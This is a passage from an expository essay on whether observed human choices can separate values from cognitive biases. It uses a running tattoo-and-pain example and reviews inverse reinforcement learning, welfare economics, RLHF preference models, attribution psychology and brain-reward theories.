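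The potential gain from understanding a bias is much larger. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) gave simulated observers an exact model of each bias, which removed the network's inaccuracy. An observer who treated a biased person as merely noisy could do worse than one who ignored the person's behaviour altogether. An observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often still did much better than one who assumed noise.

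They also found that a bias can make it easier to tell what people want. In one driving simulation, far-sighted drivers merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, so their driving revealed practically nothing about which of four reward functions they had. Short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so their driving gave the observer about one bit of information, enough to halve the number of candidates. But this helps only if the observer already knows the drivers are short-sighted.

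### When the known payoffs leave something out

The researchers knew the rewards in the simulations because they wrote them. With real people, someone has to decide what counts as a payoff, and that decision can determine whether behavior is attributed to values or to cognition before the experiment starts.

Suppose an experimenter pays Ana, Ben and Cleo to hold a hand in water for a minute. The payment is 5 for warm water and 8 for ice water, which hurts as much as the tattoo needle. Each of them counts that pain as a loss of 6, so ice water is worth only 8 − 6 = 2 to them, and they all choose warm water. When the experimenter raises the payment for ice water, they all switch once it passes 11.

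If the experimenter counts only the money as a payoff, everyone seems to be making the same mistake. They choose 5 over 8, and take the larger sum only when the difference exceeds 6. The planner that fits this behaviour subtracts 6 from anything painful. If the experimenter uses this planner to interpret their choices about tattoos, the inferred rewards are 9, 7 and 4, and a helper who trusts these numbers will give all three people a tattoo.

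The same shift occurs here because people act on the listed payoffs plus the shared value that the list omits. The observer therefore learns the shifted planner p′ and leaves the omitted value out of every reward inferred with it. If the list included half of the pain, the planner would include the other half, and the inferred rewards for the tattoo would be 6, 4 and 1.

The method gives the right answer if the list is right. If the 6 is a groundless dread, the money is the whole payoff, and the planner should contain the subtraction. But deciding whether to list the pain means deciding whether people are right to avoid it, which is what the experiment was meant to determine. Chan and colleagues raise the same difficulty when they explain why they used simulations. Researchers who asked real people for their rewards would have to interpret the answers, and if they were wrong about which biases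 affected those answers, they couldn't use the data to correct the mistake.

Filan describes making payoffs more precise by paying people in lottery tickets. A second $100 may matter less to someone than the first, but two tickets give twice the chance of the prize that one does, so they should be exactly twice as good. This assumes that people want the prize and value a chance of it in proportion to its probability, but the prospect theory studies found that people often don't treat probabilities this way. The method also measures only the payment, so an experimenter who pays 8 tickets for the ice water still has to decide whether to record the payoff as 8 or 2.

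Another option is to learn the planner only from painless tasks. If the observer assumes that the same simple planner applies everywhere, pain avoidance will appear in the inferred rewards, where most people would put it. But so will any error that people make only when something might hurt, such as exaggerating how bad it will be.

### Calling the constant part the reward

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also watch one person in many tasks, but they give the constant part the opposite label. In their model, the person acts on

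Y = θ + R

R is the reward for the task at hand, which the observer knows. θ, which they call intrinsic to the person, is the same in every task. Someone who fetches coffee, drives to work and talks to colleagues has a different goal each time, but has the same concern for health, money and moral principles throughout. For a self-driving car, R might reward parking in a tight space, while θ covers the courtesy of not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

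Amin and colleagues prove that an observer who can choose the tasks can find θ quickly. They give one state a reward of zero as a reference point and assume that θ lies between −1 and 1 everywhere else. From any other state, the person can stay there or move to the reference state, and the choice is permanent. The observer adds a task reward, R, to the state and watches what the person does. If the person stays, θ + R must be at least zero, and if the person leaves, it must be at most zero.

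Say that θ is −0.6 for a particular state.

| Task reward R | θ + R | What the person does | What the observer knows about θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | Leaves | Between −1 and 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | Leaves | Between −1 and −0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | Stays | Between −0.75 and −0.5 |
| 0.625 | 0.025 | Stays | Between −0.625 and −0.5 |

Each demonstration halves the range, so ten narrow it to about 0.002. The observer can run the search for every state at once, so a larger world doesn't require more demonstrations. The only thing the observer can't detect is a constant added to every reward, which never changes what the person does.

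This is an impressive result, but the observer who has measured θ still doesn't know whether it is a value or a cognitive quirk. The person in the table might dislike the state by 0.6, or they might feel neutral about it and have a quirk that subtracts 0.6 whenever they consider it. They would stay and leave in exactly the same tasks either way. Amin and colleagues exclude the quirk by assuming that people choose optimally, so whatever isn't in R has to be in θ. If someone tends to stay where they are out of inertia, the observer will mistake this for an intrinsic love of staying.

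We could give the same demonstrations to Shah and colleagues' method, with R as the known reward. If the network is flexible enough, it would learn a planner that adds θ to every task, and so would treat the driver's courtesy as a systematic bias against parking in certain spaces. Shah and colleagues' method would therefore correct the courtesy, while the other method would recommend it, even though both had the same data and known rewards.

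Amin and colleagues also consider an observer who can't choose the tasks. A machine proposes what to do in each new task, and the person corrects it with a demonstration only if the proposal is worse than what they would have done by more than a tolerated loss, ε. However many tasks there are, the number of corrections is at most of order d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of features that the reward depends on.

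For Ben, that is much better than a helper who explains away every refusal. But the machine does this by copying his choices, so if he avoids tattoos out of groundless fear, it will help him keep avoiding them.

### A bonus and an anaesthetic

We could also keep Ben's task the same and change how much the needle hurts. At the moment the tattoo is worth 7 − 6 = 1 to him and the transfer is worth 2, so he'll accept the tattoo for a bonus of more than 1. With an anaesthetic that removes all the pain, the tattoo would be worth 7, and he would want a bonus of more than 5 to take the transfer.

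The anaesthetic moved the tattoo from 1 behind to 5 ahead, so the pain must count for 6. We'd get the same answer from Ana, who goes from 1 ahead to 7 ahead, and from Cleo, who goes from 4 behind to 2 ahead. The experimenter didn't have to compare people or guess how much any of them likes tattoos.

The rival account, in which the 6 is a quirk, predicts the same choices. The anaesthetised needle isn't painful, so the quirk subtracts nothing, and Ben again prefers the tattoo by 5. He also accepts the same bonuses as before. With a weaker anaesthetic that removes half the pain, he would prefer the tattoo by 2 in both accounts. We can therefore use the experiment to measure the shared term, but not to determine whether it belongs in the reward or the planner.

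The size is still useful. If anaesthetic is free, the dispute hardly matters here, since a helper who believes either account can offer everyone a painless tattoo. If anaesthetic costs something, a helper who thinks pain is bad will spend up to 5 on it for Ben, because the best Ben can get without it is the transfer, worth 2. A helper who believes the rival account will spend nothing and use the needle without anaesthetic.

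The experiment can also separate the causes of an aversion. Suppose Ben preferred the tattoo by only 3 with the anaesthetic. Removing the pain would then have changed his preference by 4, and the other 2 would come from something else about needles, perhaps the sight of them. The 4 may well reflect a value and the 2 a phobia, but the bonuses would be the same if he reasonably disliked the sight of needles and irrationally exaggerated the pain.

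Other changes of circumstance have the same limitation unless we know whether they act on values or on cognition. Presumably hunger changes how much people want food, and time pressure changes how carefully they think. But a distracting task leaves less attention for the decision and can also make pain feel weaker. If Ben accepts the needle while he counts backwards in sevens, the counting might have interrupted a quirk or dulled something he minds. If he still refuses, his dislike of pain doesn't depend on careful thought, but that would also be true of a reflex.

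Kannan, Jamison and Datta note, for example, that many women who plan a natural birth ask for an epidural during labour, and that this can contribute to disappointment afterwards. *Survey of the Factors Associated with a Woman's Choice* also found that many women changed their minds. It suggests that they may not have known how severe the pain would be, or that the hospital may have used epidurals by default to get women through the hardest part. If they had misjudged the pain, the later choice is the better guide to what they want, but the earlier one may be better if they were following the default. The survey questioned women after they had given birth, so some may have misremembered what they originally wanted.

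Some apparent changes of mind may not be real. *Getting it right with discrete choice experiments* surveyed 248 people when they arrived at hospital to give birth, then checked their medical records. Their answers to a direct question about pain relief matched what they did about epidurals 58% of the time. Predictions based on their choices between hypothetical scenarios were right 60% to 71% of the time, and 76% or 77% when the predictions allowed for people who first tried another form of pain relief that didn't work. Someone who says no to an epidural may mean that they don't want one as long as the alternatives are enough. An observer who misses this condition will mistake a consistent plan for a change of mind.

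### Choices that survive a change of frame

Economists can use a person's inconsistent choices without deciding which of them reflect what the person truly wants. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008; final version 2009) proposes that we follow the person's choices when they agree with each other and, when they conflict, admit that we don't know what the person wants.

Bernheim and Rangel describe each choice by the available options and an ancillary condition, which most economists call a frame. A frame is a feature of the situation that may affect what someone chooses but that an outsider should ignore when judging the result. Typical frames are the wording of the options, the default, the time of the decision and an anchoring number. Option x is better than option y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame.

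Suppose a bidder offers $4 for a box of chocolates after hearing a low number and $6 after hearing a high one. At a price of $3, the bidder would buy the box after hearing either number, so the rule ranks buying higher. At $7, the bidder would refuse after hearing either number, so the rule ranks not buying higher. At $5, the bidder would buy only after hearing the high number, so the rule doesn't rank the two options. If the number shifted the bids by only a cent, the rule would rank the options at almost every price.

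Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* has no cycles, so it never ranks x above y, y above z and z above x. They also show that it makes the finest distinctions of any rule that never overrules a choice. But when people choose very inconsistently, P* may leave many options unranked, as *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) also points out.

Under this rule, the transfer is better for Ben if he turns down the painful tattoo however the artist words the offer and whichever option is the default. Nearly everyone's dislike of ordinary pain would pass this test, so it counts towards their welfare. Anchoring doesn't pass, because it is a response to the frame.

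The analysis depends on what counts as a frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a condition concerns the experience of an option or the act of choosing it. A red car stays red if someone else chooses it for you, so its colour is part of the option. An anaesthetic changes the experience of getting a tattoo, so the painful and painless tattoos are different options rather than one option in two frames. They treat hunger similarly, as a state that affects people's welfare.

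Some cases are harder. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) models endorsements and "best-seller" banners as adding to the value that a shopper sees in a product, which would put their effect in the reward. We could do the same with the anchoring number. Bernheim and Rangel think that treating such a number as something that matters to people's welfare would defy common sense, but this is a normative assumption that the bids don't support.

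The timing of a decision causes more problems. Someone may refuse an epidural a day in advance and ask for one during labour. One could argue that the earlier choice is better because the person was calm, or that the later one is better because by then they knew what the pain was like. Bernheim and Rangel say that patterns of choice can't resolve this kind of dispute. Asking the person which choice should count doesn't help much, because they have to answer at a particular time. An answer given before labour is another calm decision, open to the same dispute.

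A framing effect doesn't show how much anyone loses, either. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people chose between a programme that would save 200 of 600 lives for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Describing the same outcomes as deaths changed many people's answers. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) points out that both programmes save 200 lives on average, so someone who cares only about the average loses nothing by switching. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* likewise distinguishes errors on problems an experimenter has constructed from mistakes that matter in ordinary life.

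Response times can sometimes narrow the range that P* leaves open. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) uses them to locate the undistorted answer between the answers people give in two frames. In the earlier pension example, this could help estimate the share of employees who really want to join. But the researcher must still make an assumption about how the frames distort choices, for instance that they push people equally far in opposite directions.

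An error that people make in every frame remains a bigger problem. If Ben's 6 is a groundless dread that he feels under any wording of the offer, P* still ranks the transfer above the tattoo. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice if the person had misunderstood the options. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who steps into the road after looking only to the left, despite knowing that the traffic comes from the right. But that rule would not exclude Ben's choice if he understands what the needle will do and dreads it anyway.

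That makes three rules about what stays the same, and they disagree about Ben.

| | Invariance criterion | Amin and colleagues | Bernheim and Rangel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | People | Tasks | Frames |
| What the constant part becomes | Planner | Reward | Guide to welfare |
| Justified dislike of pain | Planner (wrong) | Reward (right) | Counts towards welfare (right) |
| Groundless dread that everyone always has | Planner (right) | Reward (wrong) | Counts towards welfare (wrong) |
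| Anchoring | Planner (right) | Reward, as a taste for certain numbers (wrong) | Leaves the affected choices unranked |

Each rule treats justified dislike and groundless dread alike, so it gets one right and the other wrong. This is unavoidable if the two produce the same behaviour in every person, task and frame. Bernheim and Rangel could fairly object to the word "wrong", since they define welfare by what people choose and don't claim to discover deeper objectives. A helper who adopts their definition has a consistent policy but no longer tries to find out whether Ben's dread is a mistake.

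### Training people to choose differently

A person's planner may not be stable enough for a researcher to learn it once and reuse it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (latest version 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change it deliberately. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. It needs a model of how people get from what they want to those judgements, and the researchers tried to train people to fit that model.

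Participants learned the rules of a delivery game, in which each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the destination adds 50. They then saw pairs of short routes and said which they preferred. Someone can judge a route by the points it collects (its partial return) or by how far it falls short of the best possible play (its regret). Suppose the destination is five moves away. One route makes three moves towards it and scores −3. The other makes three moves away from it but picks up two coins, so it scores −1 and has the higher partial return. But the best possible final score after this detour is 41, compared with 45 after the direct route, so the direct route has less regret.

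With ten people in each group, those trained to judge by partial return gave answers that fitted partial return better than an untrained group's answers did, and the same was true of regret. Displaying the relevant number beside each route also moved answers towards that measure. Rewording the question had a smaller effect. Asking which route had "better immediate outcomes" moved people significantly towards partial return, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" did not move them significantly towards regret.

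The interventions didn't always work as the researchers intended. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to favour a third way of judging routes also moved people significantly towards regret. When participants trained on one game and judged routes in another, training in partial return carried over but training in regret didn't. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret while learning a new game was too much mental work, and participants in that group did report more trouble concentrating. Untrained people's answers were also already fairly close to regret, which left less room for improvement. The groups were small, so the failures are weaker evidence than the successes.

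The researchers taught every group the same payoffs, so people's answers differed mainly because of how they used those payoffs. A few words in the question can be enough to change how people answer, which is a problem for any method that learns a planner in one setting and reuses it in another. The result also shows that a researcher can change part of the planner on purpose and measure the effect, as long as the rewards stay fixed.

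The researchers invented the game's payoffs, so they could keep them fixed and make a coin worth 1 point to everybody. Nobody can fix how bad pain is in that way. If a trainer teaches Ben to judge a tattoo by how it will look in a year, and Ben then accepts the needle without a bonus, he may have got over a quirk, or he may have learned to overlook pain that he still minds.

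## Rules and evidence from outside the choices

Ben turns down the painful tattoo whether he minds pain or has a quirk that makes him subtract 6 from anything painful. Changing his pay, his company or the wording of the offer doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same response every time. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out any method that uses behaviour alone, so we need other assumptions or evidence. We could restrict the kinds of planner we accept, ask Ben what he thinks of his refusal, rely on how other people would interpret it, or look at how his brain produces it.

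### A planner that ignores what the outcomes are

The rival account depends on a planner that singles out pain. We could rule out such planners by allowing only content-neutral ones, which distinguish outcomes only by their reward. Relabelling the outcomes then relabels the planner's choices and changes nothing else. A route-finding app works this way. If its user swaps the addresses of the dentist and the beach, the app swaps the routes and doesn't lengthen the one to the dentist.

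If we ignore the pain, the tattoo is worth 7 to Ben and the transfer is worth 2. Here is what two planners do, first with those values and then with the values swapped.

| Rewards | Planner that picks the highest reward | Planner that first subtracts 6 from the tattoo |
|---|---|---|
| Tattoo 7, transfer 2 | Tattoo | Transfer (2 against 1) |
| Tattoo 2, transfer 7 | Transfer | Transfer (7 against −4) |

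The first planner always picks the option worth 7. The second picks the option worth 2 in one row and the option worth 7 in the other, though the rows differ only in which option is the tattoo. The second planner therefore isn't content-neutral, so if we accept only content-neutral planners, we have to put the 6 back into Ben's reward.

The same is true of any shared value. Write σ for a relabelling of the outcomes and σR for the relabelled reward function. A content-neutral planner satisfies

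p(σR) = σ(p(R))

for every σ and every R. Now take the shifted planner, p′(R) = p(R + S), and suppose that p itself is content-neutral. Then

p′(σR) = p(σR + S)

σ(p′(R)) = σ(p(R + S)) = p(σR + σS)

If p′ is also content-neutral, these must be equal, so adding S always has the same effect as adding the relabelled σS. When p responds to differences in reward, that happens only if S gives every outcome the same number, and adding the same number to every outcome doesn't change anyone's choices. The shift therefore can't move a dislike of pain or a love of one's family into a content-neutral planner.

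Many imperfect planners are still content-neutral, including those that choose noisily or settle for any option that is good enough. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that a decision rule gives the same result after we relabel outcomes and utilities together, as long as it depends only on the number of options and their expected utilities (their average rewards weighted by probability). For example, a gamble with a three-quarters chance of the tattoo is worth 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 2 = 5.75 to Ben before counting the pain, and the sum stays the same if we swap both the names and the numbers.

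Even with only one person to observe, content neutrality also excludes the indifferent planner, which returns the same policy for every reward function. But it doesn't exclude the greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Content neutrality keeps values out of the planner without putting any biases in, so an analyst could satisfy it by treating everything people do as something they want.

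The obvious repair is to combine the two rules and assign a trait to the planner only if everyone has it and a content-neutral planner could have it. Anchoring meets both conditions if it pulls every estimate towards the last number heard, whatever is for sale. The dislike of pain meets only the first, so it stays in the reward. The combined rule improves on the invariance criterion and fits the ordinary idea that the same intelligence can serve very different aims, but it still fails in several ways.

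One problem with the combined rule is that it allows the sign-reversed pair. If p is content-neutral, so is −p, because flipping the signs and relabeling the outcomes gives the same result in either order. The rule therefore still needs Shah and colleagues' assumption that people plan almost optimally, or a similar one.

A harder problem is that many biases concern particular things. If Ben's 6 is a groundless dread of needles, a content-neutral planner can't contain it, so the dread gets counted as one of his values. In Armstrong's chocolate auction, the pull of the word "sweet" would likewise get counted as a taste for milk chocolate. Armstrong allows that a pleasant description could make people enjoy the chocolate more, just as a placebo can still partly work on people who know about it.

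Even anchoring may depend on the product, since Armstrong and Mindermann cite it as stronger for chocolate than for wine. Suppose hearing a number moves most bids a fifth of the way towards it, but moves bids for chocolates three-tenths of the way. Someone who values a box at $10 and hears $30 will bid 10 + 0.3 × 20 = $16. A content-neutral planner has to use the same fraction for every product. If that fraction is a fifth, a bid of $16 implies that the box is worth $12.50, because 12.50 + 0.2 × 17.50 = 16. The analyst will wrongly conclude that people value chocolates more after hearing a large number.

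But the evidence for this difference is weak. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. The correlation between the digits and the most they would pay was 0.42 for chocolates and 0.33 for each of two wines, a gap that could easily be chance in a group of 55. The difference also reverses on another measure. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered about 2.2 times as much for the chocolates as the fifth with the lowest, but about 3.2 times as much for either wine. So anchoring may be less tied to particular goods than the example suggests, which would help the combined rule.

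A general aversion to risk can be placed in either the reward or the planner. Some people in Anlló and colleagues' study preferred one certain point to a one-in-four chance of ten. Maybe their reward is the square root of the points, and they maximise its average. The certain point is then worth 1 and the gamble 0.25 × √10, or about 0.79, so they take the point. Or maybe their reward is the number of points, and their planner takes the square root of every reward before averaging. This leads to the same choice, and the second planner is content-neutral too, because it treats all rewards alike. A helper who accepts the first account should also take the certain point, while one who accepts the second should take the gamble, which averages more points. We could require planners to use only average rewards, which would put risk aversion in the reward. But that would also treat the extra weight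 people give to certainty as something they want, when many economists regard it as an error.

It also isn't obvious what counts as content. If $10 today and $10 next year are different outcomes, a planner that discounts the future isn't content-neutral, and impatience becomes a value. Most modellers would say that the outcome is $10 and that a planner may take the delay into account. But a defender of the rival account could treat the pain of a tattoo the same way, as something a planner may take into account and not as part of the outcome. It seems more natural to treat pain as something that happens to a person and delay as a fact about timing, but this is already a judgement about pain, which the analyst has to make before applying the rule.

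### Asking people what they stand by

Ben could make that judgement himself. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) quotes David Hume on what happens if we keep asking people for their reasons. A man exercises to stay healthy, and he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can't give any further reason for hating pain. Hume concluded that avoiding pain is an ultimate end.

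Armstrong points out in *Three anchorings* that anchoring has no such defence. He imagines two vendors, one polite and one very rude, and expects people to pay less for the rude one's chocolates. He thinks people would disagree about whether this is a bias, because rudeness doesn't change the chocolate but might be a fair reason to pay less. He expects nearly everyone to call the price difference a preference if one box is delicious and the other disgusting. He hadn't run these experiments, but the predictions are easy to believe.

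The desire for status is more like the case of the rude vendor. Ben might happily admit that he wants his colleagues' respect but be embarrassed to discover that he bought an expensive watch to impress them, even if the same desire explains both.

Asking people has a big advantage over the rules based only on what stays the same, because people can sometimes tell their own justified dislikes from groundless dread. Someone with a phobia of spiders may know that the spider is harmless and wish they weren't afraid of it. Armstrong's *What are biases anyway* makes a related point about prejudice, which has the same form as a preference. The main reason to call prejudices biases is that people often don't endorse them and would like to lose them.

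Ben will also say that he enjoys his lunch. As Armstrong points out, this counts against the account in which he hates everything he pursues only if we assume that people's statements about what they want are accurate. Speaking is behaviour too, so Ben's policy already includes his answer to every possible question. Without the assumption, someone who attributes pain avoidance to the planner could add a second quirk that makes people complain about pain. The assumption is normative, and it is safer when people talk about lunch than when they talk about status.

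A common way to improve on people's first answers is to ask what they would endorse on reflection. Armstrong quotes a definition of preferences as the choices people would make with complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of self-control. For example, de Font-Reaulx describes a person who smokes because they falsely believe that smoking hardly affects their health, and who would stop if they knew the truth. Similarly, Ben's 6 was probably a mistake about needles if he happily sits down for the tattoo after learning that the needle barely hurts, but probably not if he already knows how much it hurts and would still rather not get it.

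This works less well when there's no false belief to correct. An idealised preference is what remains after we remove a person's biases, so Armstrong warns that it would be circular to use that preference to define the biases. People also have conflicting preferences. Armstrong notes that combining these into one reward function means sacrificing some, including some the person endorses, and a sacrificed preference that still affects what the person does then counts as a bias.

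What people endorse can also depend on whom they spend time with. Steven Byrnes, who studies human motivation partly to make AI safer, gives an example in *Social drives 2*. Somebody likes both reading in bed and walking alone outside. If the people they admire praise being outdoors, they will probably see walking as what they really want and reading as an addiction that kept them in. Among people who admire the well-read, they will blame their restlessness for taking them away from the book. Byrnes thinks this division between real wants and unwelcome urges also predicts what people use willpower for, and what they would change about themselves with drugs or therapy if they could.

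Byrnes supports this claim with a theory of the brain and everyday examples rather than measurements, but it would be surprising if people's ideals owed nothing to their friends. The claim implies that Ben could stand by his refusal in one circle and call it cowardice in another, where people admire those who put up with pain. And if hardly anybody admires status-seeking, people in every circle may disown their desire for status, however much it matters to them.

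Even a dislike that people steadily endorse may not have a definite size. In a second experiment, Ariely and colleagues played a 30-second, high-pitched scream to 132 people at MIT, most of them students. They asked some whether they would hypothetically listen to it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for sounds of 10, 30 and 60 seconds. On average, those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40 cents, those who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60, and a group that got no hypothetical question asked for about 44. Everyone had just heard the noise, so they weren't guessing what it would be like, and hearing it more often didn't weaken the effect.

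Presumably nearly all of these people would have defended their dislike of the noise, yet an arbitrary question changed its price by half. So when Ben says that he minds the needle and has every right to, we learn that some of the 6 belongs in his reward, but not how much. The amount matters because the transfer is better for him only if it is greater than 5.

### How people judge one another

People usually infer what someone wants without asking. Armstrong's *Humans interpreting humans* gives some examples. A man who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face is probably angry with you. Drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. A friend who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you. Almost everyone agrees with these statements, usually including the person they describe. The statement about drunkenness is a judgement about planning, though, while the others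 concern feelings and motives.

Armstrong's explanation is that natural selection tends to reuse mental machinery. People understand others with the same machinery they use to understand themselves, and this machinery is much the same from person to person. As a result, Ana's view of Ben tends to match Cleo's view of him and his view of himself. Armstrong therefore proposes another normative assumption, that one person's model of another is evidence about the second person's preferences and rationality.

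This assumption handles the easy cases well. People agree that Ben dislikes pain, that he didn't want his bid to follow a random number, and that he isn't secretly trying to make himself miserable, so the analyst doesn't need a list of biases or a rule about signs.

It also lets an observer infer wants that a person has never had a chance to show. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten things the cousin almost certainly values, such as health. That prediction relies on a value nearly everyone shares. An observer who treated the shared concern for health as part of the planner, rather than as a value, could still predict that the cousin would scream, but would have no reason to think the scorpion was bad *for* the cousin.

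Armstrong suggests that researchers already rely on this shared understanding without noticing. When they choose the scenarios and adjust a model until the simulated agent seems human, they build in their own ideas of what is rational for a human. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, he suggests making this explicit by telling an AI that understands human concepts to read a collection of psychology research and treat it as roughly true. When a commenter asked whether this would lead to the right assumptions, Armstrong said no, but expected it to come much closer than other approaches and thought refinements might make it correct.

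But people who judge each other with the same cognitive machinery share its blind spots. A reader of *Humans interpreting humans* suggested that what people take to be their goals might only be signals. Two people in a quarrel may both be sure what the anger means, while an outsider wonders whether it is a passing tantrum, a joke or an expression of love. If people are systematically wrong about, say, why they seek status, then Ana, Cleo and Ben will all make the same mistake about Ben, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

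Psychologists have studied how people make these judgements, and one of their findings resembles the invariance criterion. Harold Kelley proposed in 1967 that people explain an action by checking how it varies. Suppose John laughs at a comedian. Observers can ask whether other people laugh at the comedian too (consensus), whether John laughs only at this comedian (distinctiveness), and whether he does so every time (consistency). Kelley predicted that observers would attribute the laughter to the comedian if all three were true.

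McArthur (1972), in *The How and What of Why*, tested the theory on male undergraduates at Yale. Sixty-four of them read about 16 events like John's laughter, each with one of the eight possible combinations of answers, and said whether something about the person, the stimulus (here the comedian), the circumstances or some mix of these had probably caused each event. Another 23 read about the events with no further information. When everyone laughed, and John laughed only at this comedian but did so every time, students chose the stimulus 61% of the time, compared with 18% in the group given no further information. When hardly anyone else laughed, and John laughed at nearly every comedian, including this one every time, they chose John 86% of the time, compared with 24% in the other group.

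Suppose that nearly everyone flinches at a tattoo needle, and that Ben always flinches at it but at little else. An observer who reasons like McArthur's students will say that the needle made him flinch. This answer is sensible but incomplete, because the needle has that effect only on people who dislike pain. Everybody dislikes pain, so the dislike doesn't distinguish Ben from anyone else, and the observer leaves it out of the explanation. The invariance criterion removes the dislike for the same reason, but assigns it to the planner instead of the needle.

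The students made a milder version of this mistake. McArthur asked them what had caused an event, not what anybody wanted, and the possible answers didn't include "something about people in general". Students who blamed a fierce dog for Sue's fear presumably assumed that Sue didn't want to be bitten.

They also did not follow the rule strictly. Consensus explained only 2.9% of the variation in their answers, compared with 10.2% for distinctiveness and 20.0% for consistency. When John laughed at almost every comedian, and always at this one, 45% of the answers gave John as the only cause even if everyone else laughed too. These students relied more on how one person behaved in different situations than on comparisons between people. But that may depend on the question asked, because *Relating Covariation Information to Causal Dimensions through Principles of Contrast and Invariance* reports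 that consensus had the strongest influence on whether people placed a cause inside or outside the person.

McArthur also found what looks like a shared bias. Students given no further information read about four ordinary events, such as Sue being afraid of the dog and Ralph tripping over Joan's feet while dancing. They attributed these events to the person 35 times and to the stimulus, such as the dog or Joan, only 3 times. But there are presumably as many clumsy Joans in the world as clumsy Ralphs, and McArthur concluded that people are biased towards explaining events by something about the person. An analyst who trusted these students' shared judgement would adopt the same bias.

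Students without further information were more likely to attribute actions and accomplishments to something about the person than they were emotions and opinions, and the kind of event explained 57% of the variation in how often they did so. People may therefore look for a cause in the needle when they read "Ben is afraid of the needle" but in Ben when they read "Ben turns down the tattoo", even though both sentences can describe the same aversion.

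### Looking inside the brain

Two people who behave identically might still work differently inside. Armstrong's *Anchoring vs taste* describes an agent that watches a film and then says how much it would pay for a bar of chocolate. In one film, somebody spins a wheel that lands on either £0.01 or £100. In another, somebody bites into the bar and finds either nuts or no nuts. The agent offers £1 after the low number or the plain bar, and £3 after the high number or the nuts, so the number and the nuts have the same visible effect.

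The agent contains a modeller, which picks out the important facts, and an assessor, which sets a price. The modeller passes on whether there are nuts but not the number from the wheel. The assessor has also seen the film, though, and the number affects the price anyway. Armstrong then assumes that anything the modeller leaves out is irrelevant to the agent's reward. This makes the nuts a matter of taste and the number a source of bias. Another agent could offer the same prices with a modeller that passes on the number and leaves out the nuts, and then the number would be a matter of taste.

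The agent's internal structure helps here only because of that added assumption. If human brains worked this way, we could find out whether Ben's modeller passes on a prediction that the needle will hurt, or whether the mere sight of the needle changes his assessment. It isn't clear that human brains have such distinct parts.

*Social drives 1* sets out Byrnes's more specific theory about the brain. In this theory the brain learns by reinforcement, much as some AI systems do, and has a built-in reward function in which pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and dozens of other things also count. Byrnes uses "reward" for a signal in the brain, so cheese isn't a reward, though eating it may cause one in a hungry mouse. An innate drive is a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem that produces such signals. A desire is a learned idea that was active just before a reward and now seems good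 in itself. Byrnes gives world peace and a nap as examples of his own desires.

Byrnes traces much of status-seeking to what he calls Approval Reward. People feel pleasure when friends, or people they admire, seem to have good feelings about them, and displeasure when those feelings seem bad. Being liked and admired therefore seems good, so people start to seek it. What they must do for it depends on their company, and could be anything from telling the truth to skateboarding well. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds.

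This would explain why it was so hard to decide whether everybody wants status. Almost everyone has the drive, but its strength differs from person to person, and the desires people learn from it differ even more. Byrnes thinks sociopaths have very little of it or none.

If this account is right, most people's brains have much the same reward function, and the invariance criterion would wrongly assign the shared part of it to the planner. Even the part of the brain that evaluates pain as bad would count as a feature of human cognition. Only differences in the strength of people's drives, and whatever each person happened to learn, would count as what they want.

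The social part of the account is speculative. Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, nobody has yet identified the groups of neurons that he thinks represent other people as friends or enemies. The claim about pain doesn't depend on those neurons, but it leaves open whether something is one of a person's values just because the brain's reward function includes it.

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin distinguishes several ways in which people treat things as valuable, including their choices, their desires and beliefs about what is good, and their innate reward functions. To judge whether one of these is a good guide, he asks whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it.

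The reward function at first seems to describe what people value quite well. Butlin thinks a normal human reward function gives positive values to food, sex and some kinds of social contact, and negative values to injury and illness. People have to learn to value books, sports and particular friends, so he regards the reward function as describing their most fundamental values. A life with a lot of reward would include plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering. It might even include knowledge and achievement, because some researchers think making progress in learning is itself rewarding.

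But Butlin also gives reasons for doubt. In one view of reinforcement learning, the learner is only part of the mind and receives its reward signal from the rest of the brain. Someone could then score highly by having electrodes in the right place. If reward is simply pleasure, a lifetime of pleasant simulated experiences would also score highly, and many philosophers deny that such a life would be good. People may not have a single reward function, since psychologists widely accept that the brain learns values through several systems, and these might use different reward functions. Reinforcement learning may also turn out to be a poor description of how people come to value things.

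Byrnes's examples show how much a reward signal can differ from a value. He describes a Sympathy Reward that makes it unpleasant to see a friend suffer. Helping the friend stops the unpleasant signal, but so does looking away, and Byrnes thinks people often learn to look away instead. A helper who treated the signal as the value might make Ana feel better by hiding her friend Ben's suffering from her. Most people would say that Ana wants Ben to be well, which is different from wanting to be unaware of his suffering.

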